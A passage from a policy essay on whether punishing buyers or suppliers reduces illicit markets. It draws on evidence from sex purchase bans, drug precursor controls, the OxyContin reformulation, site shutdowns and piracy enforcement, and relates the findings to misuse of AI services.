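The ban may also have changed what people think of buying sex. In a 1996 survey, 32% of Swedes said that men who buy sex should be treated as criminals, and in 1999, when the ban took effect, 76% supported it. The two surveys asked different questions, but the Swedish inquiry noted that opinion had not shifted similarly in Norway or Denmark. Holmström and Skilbrei add that men's support had fallen to barely 50% by 2012, and that in 2008 59% of Swedes also wanted to make selling sex a crime. The legislators had intended the seller to be seen as the victim, but many Swedes evidently disagreed.

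### What enforcement costs and achieves

Irish police, the Gardaí, say enforcing the law against buying sex is very resource-intensive. They first have to find a flat where someone sells sex, then watch the door, stop men as they leave and ask whether they paid. Buying sex is a minor offence, with a maximum fine of €500 for a first conviction, so the police cannot get a search warrant or detain a suspect for questioning. Without a confession, the case usually goes no further. Operations across sixteen police divisions, which also included welfare visits to sellers, identified 46 suspected buyers.

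Few of these cases end in a conviction. The police recorded 280 incidents between 2017 and May 2024, prosecutors had directed 161 prosecutions by August 2024, and courts had convicted 15 buyers by July 2024. In an earlier group of 81 prosecutions, judges struck out 32 cases, sometimes recommending a donation to charity, and dealt with seven more without recording a conviction. The yearly count of incidents mostly reflects police activity. It rose from 10 in 2018 to 92 in 2019, when the police held several national days of action, then fell to 16 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

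These figures imply a very small expected penalty. Fifteen convictions in about seven years is roughly two a year. Nobody knows how many purchases take place, but if there were 100,000 a year, the chance of conviction for each would be one in 50,000 and the expected fine would be one cent. Even a man who would pay €10,000 to keep a conviction from his family would expect to lose only 20 cents. The police recorded 342 potential offenders over the period, so on the same assumption the chance of being stopped would be higher, at about one in 2,200 purchases. Any deterrence from the Irish law must come largely from buyers who overestimate the risk or who object to breaking the law at all.

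Swedish police had an easier task because they concentrated on the street, where they could see the buyer and seller meet. They waited until the sexual act had begun and then intervened. Eight in ten of the buyers prosecutors dealt with confessed, and most of those received a fine without a trial. Even so, police and prosecutors said they could have caught far more buyers, and that one reason they did not was that the low penalty gave the offence low priority. The inquiry proposed raising the maximum sentence from six months to a year, and Sweden did so in 2011.

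The French police have been more active than the Northern Irish police. In Northern Ireland, the police recorded 23 offences and made 15 arrests. The number of convictions is uncertain. According to Nordic Model Now's *Response to the Queen's University Belfast review* (2019), the researchers counted two and the Northern Irish justice department counted five. Officers said they gave priority to cases with the most serious harm to victims. In France, charges for all prostitution-related offences rose from 799 in 2016 to 2,072 in 2017, and most of the sellers Le Bail's team interviewed had noticed more fines.

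### Online, indoors and abroad

Buyers and sellers in several countries moved online after the bans. In Sweden, escort advertisements aimed at men buying from women rose from 304 in 2006 to 6,965 in 2014, according to a Stockholm county study that Holmström and Skilbrei cite. In Northern Ireland, the share of surveyed buyers who used the internet rose from 50.3% to 74.5%. But one seller can post many advertisements, and the internet was also changing prostitution in countries without a ban. The Swedish inquiry noted that online prostitution was more extensive in Norway and Denmark than in Sweden, and concluded that the ban had not pushed the street trade online. Holmström and Skilbrei don't consider the ban the cause of the shift either, though they think it may have influenced how the shift happened. It is unknown how much of the growth was displacement.

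Researchers have measured displacement to other countries even less well. Norway made it a crime for its citizens to buy sex abroad. The Swedish inquiry declined to recommend a similar unrestricted rule, because Swedish courts normally require an act committed abroad to be a crime in both countries. A Swedish buyer could therefore travel to Denmark and buy sex there without breaking Swedish law.

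### Sellers' safety

A ban on buying sex can make the remaining buyers more dangerous on average without increasing the number of dangerous ones. Suppose a seller meets 100 buyers a month, five of them violent. The law deters 20 of the harmless buyers and none of the violent ones. The risk per meeting rises from 5% to 6.25%, but the seller still meets five violent buyers. Total violence rises only if the seller, now short of money, accepts buyers they would previously have refused or agrees to meet in less safe places.

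There is evidence that some sellers bear part of the penalty meant for buyers. Buyers who fear arrest want to agree terms quickly, which gives sellers less time to judge them, and many prefer the seller to come to them. Some people interviewed in the Swedish studies had stopped working from their own rooms, although they considered these safer. Women in Norway's street market reported a weaker bargaining position and more fear. Prices also fell, though Vista Analyse attributed this more to competition across Europe than to the law. In the model of Becker and colleagues, sellers leave the market until the price they receive has recovered. Sellers with few other options may instead stay and earn less, and so bear part of the penalty.

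Whether violence increased is disputed. Vista Analyse found no clear evidence of an increase in Norway, and the Norwegian police had no indication of one. In Ireland, Rosie Campbell and colleagues analysed 14,370 reports that sellers made to a safety scheme, Ugly Mugs, between 2015 and 2019, and found two- to fourfold increases in several types of crime. These counts depend on how many people use the scheme and how readily they report, so they cannot measure the rate of violence. Ellison and colleagues also found a small rise in crime against sellers, but the Northern Ireland Department of Justice says that nobody can attribute it to the law. The department accepts that fear of crime had grown and left sellers feeling more marginalised. Some Swedish sellers, however, said they felt safer because they could threaten to report a violent or non-paying customer.

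### Trafficking

In theory, a ban could either increase or reduce trafficking. The economists Seo-Young Cho, Axel Dreher and Eric Neumayer distinguish a scale effect, in which legal prostitution enlarges the market and attracts more traffickers, from a substitution effect, in which buyers may prefer legal sellers to trafficked ones. Their comparison of countries found more reported trafficking where buying, selling and procuring were all legal. Niklas Jakobsson and Andreas Kotsadam found the same pattern in a separate study, with the least trafficking where prostitution was illegal and the most where both prostitution and procuring were legal.

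Holmström and Skilbrei note that both teams urged caution, because countries with well-funded police find more victims than countries that don't look for them. Comparing countries at one time also can't rule out that the more permissive ones attract traffickers for some other reason. In 2017 the legal scholar Simon Hedlin used a better design, difference-in-differences, to study the Norwegian ban. He also found less trafficking after the ban, but his study relied on the same kind of reported cases.

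The economists Samuel Lee and Petra Persson modelled a market in which some sellers are voluntary and others coerced. In their model, a ban on buying cuts demand for both, so any ban that reduces trafficking also harms voluntary sellers. They suggested licensing voluntary sellers and punishing only those who buy from unlicensed sellers.

Police records in individual countries don't settle whether bans on buying sex reduce trafficking. Ireland recorded between 16 and 33 trafficking incidents a year from 2017 to 2023, too few to show a trend. Northern Ireland's official evaluation concluded that, without evidence of a fall in demand, nobody could determine the law's effect on trafficking. Sex Workers Alliance Ireland, which campaigns against the ban, cited the same evaluation in *Demand for sex work has not decreased in Northern Ireland* as proof that trafficking had risen by 26%. A ban may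 also help the police find more victims, so recorded cases could rise because the law was working. Norwegian police, for example, use information from the buyers they catch to pursue traffickers and pimps.

### A retracted claim about rape

In March 2024 the economist Riccardo Ciacci published an article claiming that the Swedish ban had increased recorded rape by as much as 62%. He suggested that some men who could no longer buy sex committed rape instead. The article attracted wide attention on social media, and the *Journal of Population Economics* retracted it in June 2025.

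Adema, Folke and Rickne (2025), in *Re-Analysis of Ciacci, R. (2024)*, showed that the number of reported rapes had been flat around 1999 and that modelling and coding errors had produced Ciacci's result. The journal's committee had found that two or more variables moved so closely together that the model could not separate their effects. Retraction Watch's *Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction* describes the dispute in detail. Neither the journal nor Ciacci's university found misconduct, and Ciacci rejects the retraction, arguing that a result that changes under other methods is not necessarily wrong. Ciacci (2025) replied in *Re-Analysis of Adema et al. (2025a)* that coding mistakes did not cause the large estimate. In *No Evidence that Banning the Purchase of Sex Increases Rape*, Adema, Folke and Rickne (2026) then re-analysed both the retracted article and a follow-up. After correcting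 the analysis to match the methods the articles described, they found no evidence of an increase.

A single national law is hard to study this way because no region is left without the law for comparison. Ciacci's earlier working paper tried to get round this by using regional differences in access to sex tourism, assuming that a ban matters less to men who can easily travel to a country where buying sex is legal. The retracted article developed from this paper, so the paper is not reliable evidence about sex tourism or rape.

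The libertarian Cato Institute's *Do Prostitution Laws Affect Rape Rates?* summarises a separate study of Europe, which found that prohibiting prostitution increased rape rates and liberalising it reduced them. The study covers many countries and does not depend on Ciacci's calculations, but it does depend on comparable rape statistics, and recorded rates vary with the legal definition of rape and victims' willingness to go to the police.

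### Disagreements about data and about prostitution

Better data could settle some of these disputes. A reliable count of indoor sellers before and after a ban would show whether the market had shrunk or moved, and regular surveys of sellers would measure violence better than reports to a safety scheme.

Other disagreements would remain, because the two sides don't count the same things as harm. Supporters of the bans regard every purchase as harmful, so they would count 20 fewer harmless customers in the example above as a success. Critics count violence, lost income and trafficking as harm, but not a purchase between consenting adults, so they would see the same change as a loss to the seller. The Swedish inquiry acknowledged that sellers felt more stigma after the ban, but considered this a positive effect because the aim was to combat prostitution. Reactions to the Irish review divided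 similarly. Amnesty Ireland (2025), which campaigns for decriminalisation, called it a missed opportunity and said that the law forces sellers to live in a violent system. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, which supports the law, called for more help for people who want to leave prostitution.

### Punishing people who ask an AI for harmful output

A person who asks an AI system for a fake nude or a scam email is harder to catch than a man buying sex. The request happens in private, police have no flat to watch, and the victim may never find out. There are many potential offenders, and police forces that have convicted two buyers a year are unlikely to find many of them. Some governments have nonetheless made it a crime to create or request sexual deepfakes. Evidence from sex purchase laws suggests that these offences will deter some casual users, particularly those who fear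 exposure, but will have little effect on committed ones unless police enforce them heavily.

AI companies' records could change this, at least on services that the companies run themselves. The main obstacle in Ireland was proving what had happened behind a closed door, and a stored request shows what the user asked for without a confession. But the police need legal power to obtain the record. If legislators make the offence as minor as the Irish one, with no search warrants, the police may be unable to get the best evidence available.

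Moving elsewhere is also easier with AI. A buyer of sex who avoids the street still has to find a seller and travel, but someone refused by one AI service can try another within minutes or run an open-weight model at home. The most troubling side effect of sex purchase laws, however, has no close parallel in AI. When these laws deter buyers, some sellers have to accept more dangerous clients to make up the lost income. Deterring casual users of a nudification tool doesn't put anyone in that position, because software provides the service.

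## Making the supplier the criminal: drugs and closed advertising sites

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) observe in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that drug policy in the United States has mostly targeted supply. Sellers are an attractive target because there are fewer of them than buyers. Convicting a dealer who serves 50 people can interrupt all of their purchases, whereas an Irish police officer who catches a man buying sex has stopped one customer. But those 50 people still want the drug, and another dealer may soon serve them.

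### Why supply measures work and why they wear off

Police and regulators can seize goods, close websites, imprison sellers or cut off ingredients. Sellers raise prices to cover the cost and customers buy less, as in the market that Becker and colleagues modelled. Some sellers dilute the product instead of raising the price.

Rydell and Everingham (1994) quantified this chain in *Controlling Cocaine*, a study for RAND, an American policy research institute. They estimated that an extra $246 million a year for domestic enforcement would raise cocaine dealers' costs by about $750 million, or 2% of the $37.6 billion that users spent on the drug. Dealers would pass the increase on, raising the price by 2%. With the demand elasticity of −0.5 they assumed, consumption would then fall by 1%, partly at once and partly over several years as fewer people started using cocaine and more stopped.

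A permanent increase in dealers' costs has a lasting effect on the price of a drug, but a sudden shortage usually doesn't. Suppose a drug sells for 10 a gram, which just covers the cost of supplying it, and the police arrest half the sellers. The shortage pushes the price up to 30. Anyone who can supply the drug for 12, including the cost of the extra risk, can now make 18 a gram. Newcomers will keep entering until the price falls to about 12, so once they have had time to set up, the price is only about 2 higher than before the arrests.

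Buyers can also change what they buy. Alpert and colleagues separate this response from the entry of new sellers because a measure that blocks all new sellers can still fail if buyers can switch to something else. According to the American Economic Association, drug researchers call both responses the "balloon" effect because pressure in one place makes the problem reappear in another.

### Methamphetamine and its ingredients

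Methamphetamine makers in the early 1990s relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also used in ordinary medicines. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of these chemicals. Seizures in 1994 and 1995 totaled 830 million tablets, according to lecture notes by Porreca.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened next. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions to drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Felony arrests for methamphetamine also fell by half, most likely because people were using less of the drug rather than because police were enforcing the law less, since hospital admissions fell by the same proportion. But they found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

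The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests took longer, but were close to their earlier levels within eighteen months. If hospital admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily over eighteen months, the number avoided would equal about four and a half months of normal admissions. That would be a benefit to the people who stayed out of hospital, but a small one for what may have been the most successful operation of its kind.

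Dobkin and Nicosia described it as possibly the Drug Enforcement Administration's "greatest success" in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug. In their conclusion, which Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*, they attributed the success to a highly concentrated supply of ingredients, and doubted that anyone could repeat it with cocaine or heroin, whose sources are less centralised. According to Alpert and colleagues, such controls don't last long because makers can switch from regulated chemicals to unregulated ones.

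Later controls on ingredients had even less effect on the drug's use. Many American states restricted sales of the over-the-counter medicines that small producers bought, and Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective*, estimated that this cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared a state that went further and required a prescription with a synthetic control. They found fewer small laboratories but no effect on the price of methamphetamine, and concluded that the law was unlikely to make much difference to use because production could move out of state. A count of closed laboratories can therefore mislead in the same way as a count of arrests, because when a home laboratory that makes a few doses closes, a large producer elsewhere can take over its customers.

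It also matters who replaces the suppliers a law drives out. Small-scale producers dominated the Czech methamphetamine market when the country regulated the same ingredients. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (2020) reports no change in overall arrests attributable to the rules, but growing involvement of organised crime and foreign nationals. Groups with international connections could still get the ingredients easily after small producers no longer could.

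### A safeguard inside the product: OxyContin

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone. The pill releases its dose over twelve hours, but people could get the whole dose at once by crushing the original version and then swallowing, snorting or injecting it. In April 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped shipping the old one. Of all the supply measures that researchers have evaluated, this is the closest to building a safeguard into an AI model. The manufacturer changed its own product to obstruct the most dangerous misuse, and patients who swallowed the pill whole still got the same pain relief.

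The new pill did reduce misuse. In a national survey, the share of people who said they had used OxyContin without a prescription, or only for the feeling it gave, fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. People could still swallow too many pills. Some users also published ways to defeat the coating by baking, freezing or soaking the pill, but these methods took enough time and effort to put most people off.

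Because Purdue changed the pill everywhere at once, Alpert and colleagues compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. The new pill had more misuse to prevent where the earlier rate was higher, and between 2004 and 2009 that rate ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Before 2010, heroin death rates had almost the same level and trend in both groups of states. From 2011, they rose much faster in the states with more misuse. By 2013, a state whose earlier misuse rate was one percentage point higher had about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, and its misuse rate had fallen by 0.8 points more. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage point of misuse that the new pill prevented.

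Heroin deaths nationwide doubled between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimated that they would have risen by only 21% without the new pill, which makes it responsible for as much as 80% of the increase. That figure is less secure than the comparison between states, because it relies on a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse. Other researchers have argued that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also saw a slight rise in heroin deaths from 2007, but they note that this does not explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010. Their result held when they excluded Florida, which closed many clinics that overprescribed opioids at about the same time, and when they allowed for unemployment and state drug policies. OxyContin misuse predicted the rise in heroin deaths, while misuse of painkillers in general did not.

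Alpert and colleagues found no reduction in total overdose deaths. Deaths from heroin, and probably from fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, offset any fall in deaths from prescription opioids. This can happen even if few people switch. Suppose 100 people misuse a pill and each has a 1% chance of dying in a year, so one death is expected. A safeguard makes 40 give it up, but ten of those switch to a drug with a 4% risk of death. The 60 who continue account for 0.6 expected deaths and the ten who switch for 0.4, so the total is still one. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment, in which a third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs. Of these, 70% had switched to heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs.

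When the American Economic Association wrote about the study, Alpert suggested that a pill that is hard to crush might bring a later benefit by stopping people from becoming addicted in the first place. That benefit had not appeared by 2017. In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2021) extended the comparison to that year and found that deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine, and overdose deaths overall, had grown faster in the states more exposed to the change. They argue that new customers helped the illegal market to expand and develop new products, which then reached other people. The later estimates need more caution than the early ones, because over seven years states have more time to diverge for unrelated reasons, including when fentanyl happened to reach their dealers.

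Purdue's safeguard did what its designers intended, and the harm came from an available and more dangerous substitute, so the OxyContin case doesn't show that safeguards are useless. People who misuse AI also don't face withdrawal if they stop, as people with an opioid addiction do. Someone who wanted a fake nude out of curiosity may give up when a chatbot refuses. But AI safeguards are weaker in one way. People who wanted to defeat the pill's coating had to bake or soak each pill, whereas one person can write a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and thousands can copy it until the developer blocks it.

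### Closing the sex advertising sites

In early 2018 two websites carried most of the advertisements for commercial sex in the United States. Craigslist ran them in its personals section, and Backpage, the larger, had annual revenue of $135 million by 2015. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act had protected such sites from liability for what users posted. On March 21 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed that protection from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personals section two days later. On April 6, five days before FOSTA came into force, the Department of Justice seized Backpage after a money laundering indictment against its founders. A study of the two closures therefore cannot isolate the effect of the law, because prosecutors closed Backpage using an offence that already existed.

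Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, used the same kind of comparison as Alpert and colleagues. They measured how many sex advertisements per person the two sites had carried in 153 cities before the closures, then checked whether changes were larger in the cities that had relied on the sites most. For every advertisement that disappeared, sellers posted 0.73 more on other sites by the seventh month. Nationally, advertising and visits to these sites returned almost to their old levels within six months.

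Over 75% of the increase went to sites outside the United States, where FOSTA doesn't apply. Some American sites moved their registration abroad, one to Paris and another to the UK. The new sites were easy to find, since almost all appeared in the first twenty Google results for searches such as "Backpage alternative site". They looked and worked much like the old ones. Traffic spread over more sites than before.

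Supporters of FOSTA hoped that closing the sites would reduce trafficking. Opponents feared more violence, because sellers who could no longer screen clients online might return to the street. Zeng and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on any of the four outcomes they measured.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the closures | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sex trafficking cases | −2.5% | −33% to +28% |
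| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Female homicides | −1.6% | −23% to +20% |
| Rapes | +2.0% | −4% to +8% |

The ranges in the last column are calculated from the standard errors that Zeng and colleagues published, and two of the ranges are very wide. An earlier study that they cite estimated that Craigslist's entry into sex advertising had cut female homicides by 10–17%. Undoing a 10% fall would mean a rise of 11%, well inside the range for homicides, so the data neither confirm nor rule out the opponents' fear. The estimate for trafficking is even less informative, because it depends on cases that the police, charities or journalists reported. The homicide and rape figures cover all victims, not only people selling sex, and the data end nine months after the closures.

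The finding about advertisements is much firmer, and it agrees with other research on illegal markets online. Zeng and colleagues cite two studies of darknet markets, hidden websites where people sell drugs, in which closing one or two large sites only sent their customers to the remaining ones. In a third, the authorities pursued individual sellers and left the sites open, and illegal sales fell without a matching rise elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) found in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that activity on three other sites rose after a large deepfake site closed in 2025.

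### What supply control costs

Rydell and Everingham's study for RAND is the best-known attempt to compare the cost of supply measures with an alternative. They compared treatment for heavy cocaine users with three supply programmes, which were action in coca-growing countries, interception of smuggled cocaine, and domestic enforcement against dealers. For each of the four, they estimated how much more the government would have to spend in the first year so that the reductions in cocaine use over 15 years would add up to 1% of one year's consumption, after discounting later years. They also estimated how much each extra dollar would save in crime and lost productivity.

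| Programme | Extra spending for the same reduction | Saving per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Action in source countries | $783 million | $0.15 |
| Interception of smuggled cocaine | $366 million | $0.32 |
| Domestic enforcement | $246 million | $0.52 |
| Treatment of heavy users | $34 million | $7.46 |

At an average of $1,740 per course, the $34 million for treatment would pay for about 19,500 courses. Each lasted 0.3 years, 80% of patients stayed off drugs during that time, and a heavy user consumed about 120 grams a year, so the saving during treatment would be 0.6 tonnes. Rydell and Everingham also assumed that 13% of patients would not return to heavy use afterwards, although some would relapse later, which would save another 2.4 tonnes over the following years. The total of 3 tonnes was 1% of the 300 tonnes that Americans used annually. Even if treatment had no effect after it ended,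 the same reduction would cost five times as much, or $170 million, which would still be cheaper than domestic enforcement.

The demand-side programme in RAND's study was drug treatment. Rydell and Everingham described the arrest and imprisonment of users as "beyond the scope" of the study, so it does not support the claim that punishing buyers is cheaper than punishing sellers. The results also do not carry over easily to AI, because treatment works by reducing a user's need for the drug, and there is no established treatment for wanting to defraud people or make fake nudes of them.

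In 1995, during a dispute over the federal drug budget, Lee Brown, who directed drug policy in the Clinton White House, cited the study to Congress in support of treatment. Congressional critics of the administration preferred a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which put the cost of a 1% reduction through interception near the source countries at a few tens of millions of dollars, rather than hundreds of millions. A National Research Council committee assessed both studies at the request of the White House drug office and in 1999 rejected both as a basis for policy.

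A National Research Council committee thought RAND's model was a coherent way to think about the cocaine market. But it found that the model made many unsubstantiated assumptions about how people produce, sell and use cocaine, and that plausible changes to these could alter the numbers and reverse the main conclusions. The committee criticised the rival study for attributing every departure from a smooth decline in cocaine prices to interception, when other factors also affect prices.

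In *Response to the National Research Council's Assessment of RAND's "Controlling Cocaine" Study*, Caulkins, Chiesa and Everingham (2000) argued for RAND that most of the council's criticisms misunderstood the model or made little difference to its results. They accepted that two might be valid. First, the data on how well treatment works may have been too poor for this purpose, for example because people who enter treatment may be those who were most ready to stop anyway. Second, price increases might pass down the supply chain differently from what the model assumed. If street dealers add a fixed sum to what they pay, an extra dollar on the import price adds a dollar to the street price. If they add a percentage, it adds several dollars, and intercepting shipments becomes a much better use of money.

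Caulkins and colleagues replied that a model can help with decisions even if it may be wrong, which is reasonable up to a point. The study is good evidence that supply control was expensive under the assumptions most researchers then shared, but weak evidence for the exact seven-to-one ratio between enforcement and treatment. RAND's figures are more than 30 years old and describe a plant-based drug that smugglers had to carry across a border.

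### When the effect lasts

Supply measures have the largest effect when there are few suppliers. The methamphetamine operation worked because a small number of firms handled the ingredients, and the new OxyContin reached the whole market because only Purdue made the pill. Two sites dominated sex advertising, and the closures there also had an immediate effect. However, a concentrated market can still recover.

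Recovery depends on how hard it is for other suppliers to enter the market. Setting up an advertising site abroad took little money or skill, and several already existed. Methamphetamine producers had to find other chemicals, which took months. Nobody could legally make the old version of OxyContin, so misuse of that pill stayed down. Entry seems to be getting easier in drug markets generally. Midgette and Reuter (2024) think synthetic drugs are harder to control than plant-based ones because they are cheap and hard to detect, have complex distribution networks, and can be made from many alternative ingredients.

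Even where new suppliers cannot enter the market, buyers may have a close substitute, as OxyContin users had in heroin. Alpert and colleagues suggest that measures covering a drug and its substitutes may work better than those aimed at a single product. They also think a reformulation like Purdue's could be more effective in countries where opioid misuse is only beginning, because fewer dependent users would look for a replacement.

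Few real measures have met all three conditions. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* (2022) describes isolated falls in supply, such as the heroin shortages in Australia in 2000 and in Western Europe in 2010, but all were temporary, and nobody is sure what caused them. The review also says that available research does not suggest that arresting dealers or seizing drugs has a long-term effect on supply.

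AI services differ greatly on these conditions. Nudification sites resemble the advertising sites because they are quick to open, easy to find through a search engine, and much alike. Closing a few of them is likely to have little lasting effect. Newcomers can't easily replace the few companies behind the most capable general-purpose models, because training one costs so much. A safeguard on those models could have a lasting effect on misuse that needs their full ability. For anything an open-weight model can do nearly as well, the safeguard will mostly stop people who don't know about the alternative or won't take the trouble to install it. The safeguard's value will therefore shrink as open-weight models improve.

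## Users and operators pursued in the same market: piracy and paid cyberattacks

Laws against buying sex and laws against selling drugs apply to different goods, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of whether pursuing buyers works better than pursuing sellers. Governments have tried both approaches on online piracy (copying or viewing music and films without the copyright holder's permission) and on websites that sell cyberattacks. These markets also resemble AI services more closely than the drug market does.

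In peer-to-peer file sharing, people's computers send files directly to one another, so a copyright holder who joins the network can see the internet address of everyone sharing a film. In streaming, people watch through a website, so outsiders cannot easily identify them. Governments have therefore pursued users mostly for file sharing and operators mostly for running websites.

### Threatening file sharers in Sweden and France

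In April 2009 a new Swedish law let copyright holders find out who was behind an internet address. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and estimated that the law cut Swedish internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% in its first six months. If the whole fall in traffic came from file sharing, file sharing must have fallen by much more than 16%. After six months the effects had almost disappeared, and they thought this was probably because the authorities enforced the law weakly.

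In an earlier version of the research, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), Adermon and Liang estimated that the law increased physical music sales by 27% and digital music sales by 48%, but found no significant effect on sales of cinema tickets or DVDs.

France gave file sharers two warnings before any penalty, first by email and then by registered letter. After a third offence within a year, a new agency, Hadopi, could refer the case to the criminal courts, where a judge could suspend the person's internet access for up to a month. Parliament debated the law in spring 2009, and it took effect that October. Hadopi sent its first warnings in September 2010.

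*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared French sales on Apple's iTunes with sales in five other European countries. French sales rose 22–25% above the comparison group from March 2009, when the parliamentary debate made the law widely known. Nobody received a warning until about eighteen months later. The gain lasted until at least May 2011, when the data end. It may have been shrinking by then, but the figures were too noisy to tell.

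*Le Monde* suggested that the iPhone, whose owners buy music on iTunes, might instead have raised French sales that month. Danaher, Smith and Telang replied that ownership of Apple devices had grown about as fast in the comparison countries. They also found that sales of rap and hip hop, the most pirated genres, rose by 30%, compared with 7% for classical, folk, Christian and jazz music. One would expect this if pirates had started paying, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an equal rise in every genre. The recording industry's trade body paid Danaher to present the findings, although the team did the research independently.

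Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) surveyed French internet users for *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* and reached a different conclusion. People who thought Hadopi likely to catch them were no less likely to share files illegally, and they did not share less. Those who knew many other pirates tended to switch to methods that Hadopi could not monitor. Arnold and colleagues attributed the rise in iTunes sales to public education about lawful services, but the timing is a problem for that explanation because Hadopi did not begin its own campaigns until mid-2010. The survey also compares people in France only with one another, so it would miss any deterrent effect that the law had on all of them equally.

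Arnold and colleagues also explain why a system of warnings might deter so little. The first warning carries no penalty, so the risk of detection gives nobody a reason not to start sharing files. A person can stop when the warning arrives. *Digital Piracy Under a Graduated Response Policy*, a later paper, presents a model in which a higher chance of detection can even increase piracy, because people who expect a warning soon have less future piracy to protect by being careful now. In this model, only a heavier punishment is certain to reduce piracy.

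Few people were ever punished. By December 2013 Hadopi had sent 2.4 million first warnings, and only 54 cases had led to legal action. That year the government dropped disconnection as a penalty, according to Techdirt's *In 10 Years Of Existence, The Long-Running French Farce Known As Hadopi* (2020). By late 2017 the courts had handed down 583 decisions, including 189 criminal convictions (TorrentFreak, 2017). Over its first ten years the agency cost taxpayers €82 million, while file sharers paid €87,000 in fines (TorrentFreak, 2020). The fines came to about one cent for each of the 8.3 million people who used file-sharing networks in 2009.

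The number of fines is a poor measure of Hadopi's success, because someone who stops after a warning is never fined. Danaher and colleagues estimated the extra iTunes revenue at €13.8 million a year. About 70% of that, or €9.7 million, went to artists and labels, which is close to Hadopi's average cost of €8.2 million a year. But the revenue estimate covers only one shop and one product and stops in 2011, while the agency went on spending. Part of the extra revenue is also a transfer from listeners to record companies rather than a gain to society.

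Hadopi and its successor, the regulator Arcom, point to how few people reoffend. Hadopi's *Bilan d'activité 2019* says that it detected no repeat after a first warning in 70% of cases. Some of those people may have moved to streaming, which the system cannot detect. Arcom's *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025) reports that the number of file-sharing users had fallen from 8.3 million to 1.3 million by 2025, when 80% of people using illegal services streamed or downloaded directly from websites. Faster connections made streaming easier over the same years, so it is unclear how much of the fall the warnings caused.

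### Closing kino.to

On June 8, 2011, German police seized kino.to, a website that linked to about 20,000 films and had 79% of the German market for illegal streaming. Courts later sentenced six of its managers to up to four and a half years in prison. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) uses the browsing records of 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the UK for all of 2011. Almost nobody outside Germany used kino.to, so the other three countries served as the comparison group.

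German visits to illegal streaming sites would have fallen by about 79% after kino.to was shut down if nobody had switched to another site. They actually fell by 27% among people who had used kino.to and by 4.5% in Germany overall. The drop was largest in the first five weeks, and by the end of the year total visits had almost returned to their old level. Aguiar and colleagues found no overall increase in visits to cinema websites, paid video services or Amazon's DVD pages.

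Kino.to mostly linked to films on other companies' servers, so a rival could link to the same copies. A new site, kinoX.to, opened four weeks after the police operation. Another four weeks later, it and an older competitor, movie2k.to, each had about a third of the market, and seventeen smaller sites shared the rest. Police repeating the operation would have had several targets instead of one.

Publicity also seems to have brought in new users. Among Germans who had never visited kino.to, those who read a news article about the closure increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35%. The increase came mainly from articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. Only 100 people in the sample were in this group, and people who choose to read about a piracy site may already be curious about piracy.

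Aguiar and colleagues concluded that the closure made society worse off, because viewers lost films they had enjoyed and film companies gained nothing measurable. They roughly estimated the viewers' loss at €1 million to €37 million a week, excluding the police operation, whose cost they did not know. Whether the pleasure of watching a pirated film should count as a benefit is debatable. Few people would count a user's enjoyment of a fake nude as a benefit, so the more useful finding for AI misuse is how quickly users moved to other sites.

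### Blocking one site or many

British courts have ordered internet providers to block access to piracy sites. The sites stay online, and users can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a connection comes from. The providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then a dominant site, in April 2012. They blocked 19 sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014.

*Website Blocking Revisited* (2016) reports that the single block in 2012 had only a small effect on total piracy and none on paid streaming. After that block, users went to other piracy sites and to VPNs. The paper also reports that the 2013 blocks significantly reduced piracy and increased the use of paid services. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) found that the 53 blocks in 2014 also reduced piracy and increased the use of lawful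 subscription sites by 7–12%.

Danaher, Hersh and colleagues think blocking many sites works because it makes piracy more trouble. Someone who loses one site can switch to another they know. If that is blocked too, they have to find a new one, learn how it works and decide whether to trust it, which makes a monthly subscription more appealing. It is unknown how long the effect lasts, because the researchers followed users for only three months after each wave of blocking, according to Advanced Television's *Multi-site blocking best anti-piracy weapon* (2020).

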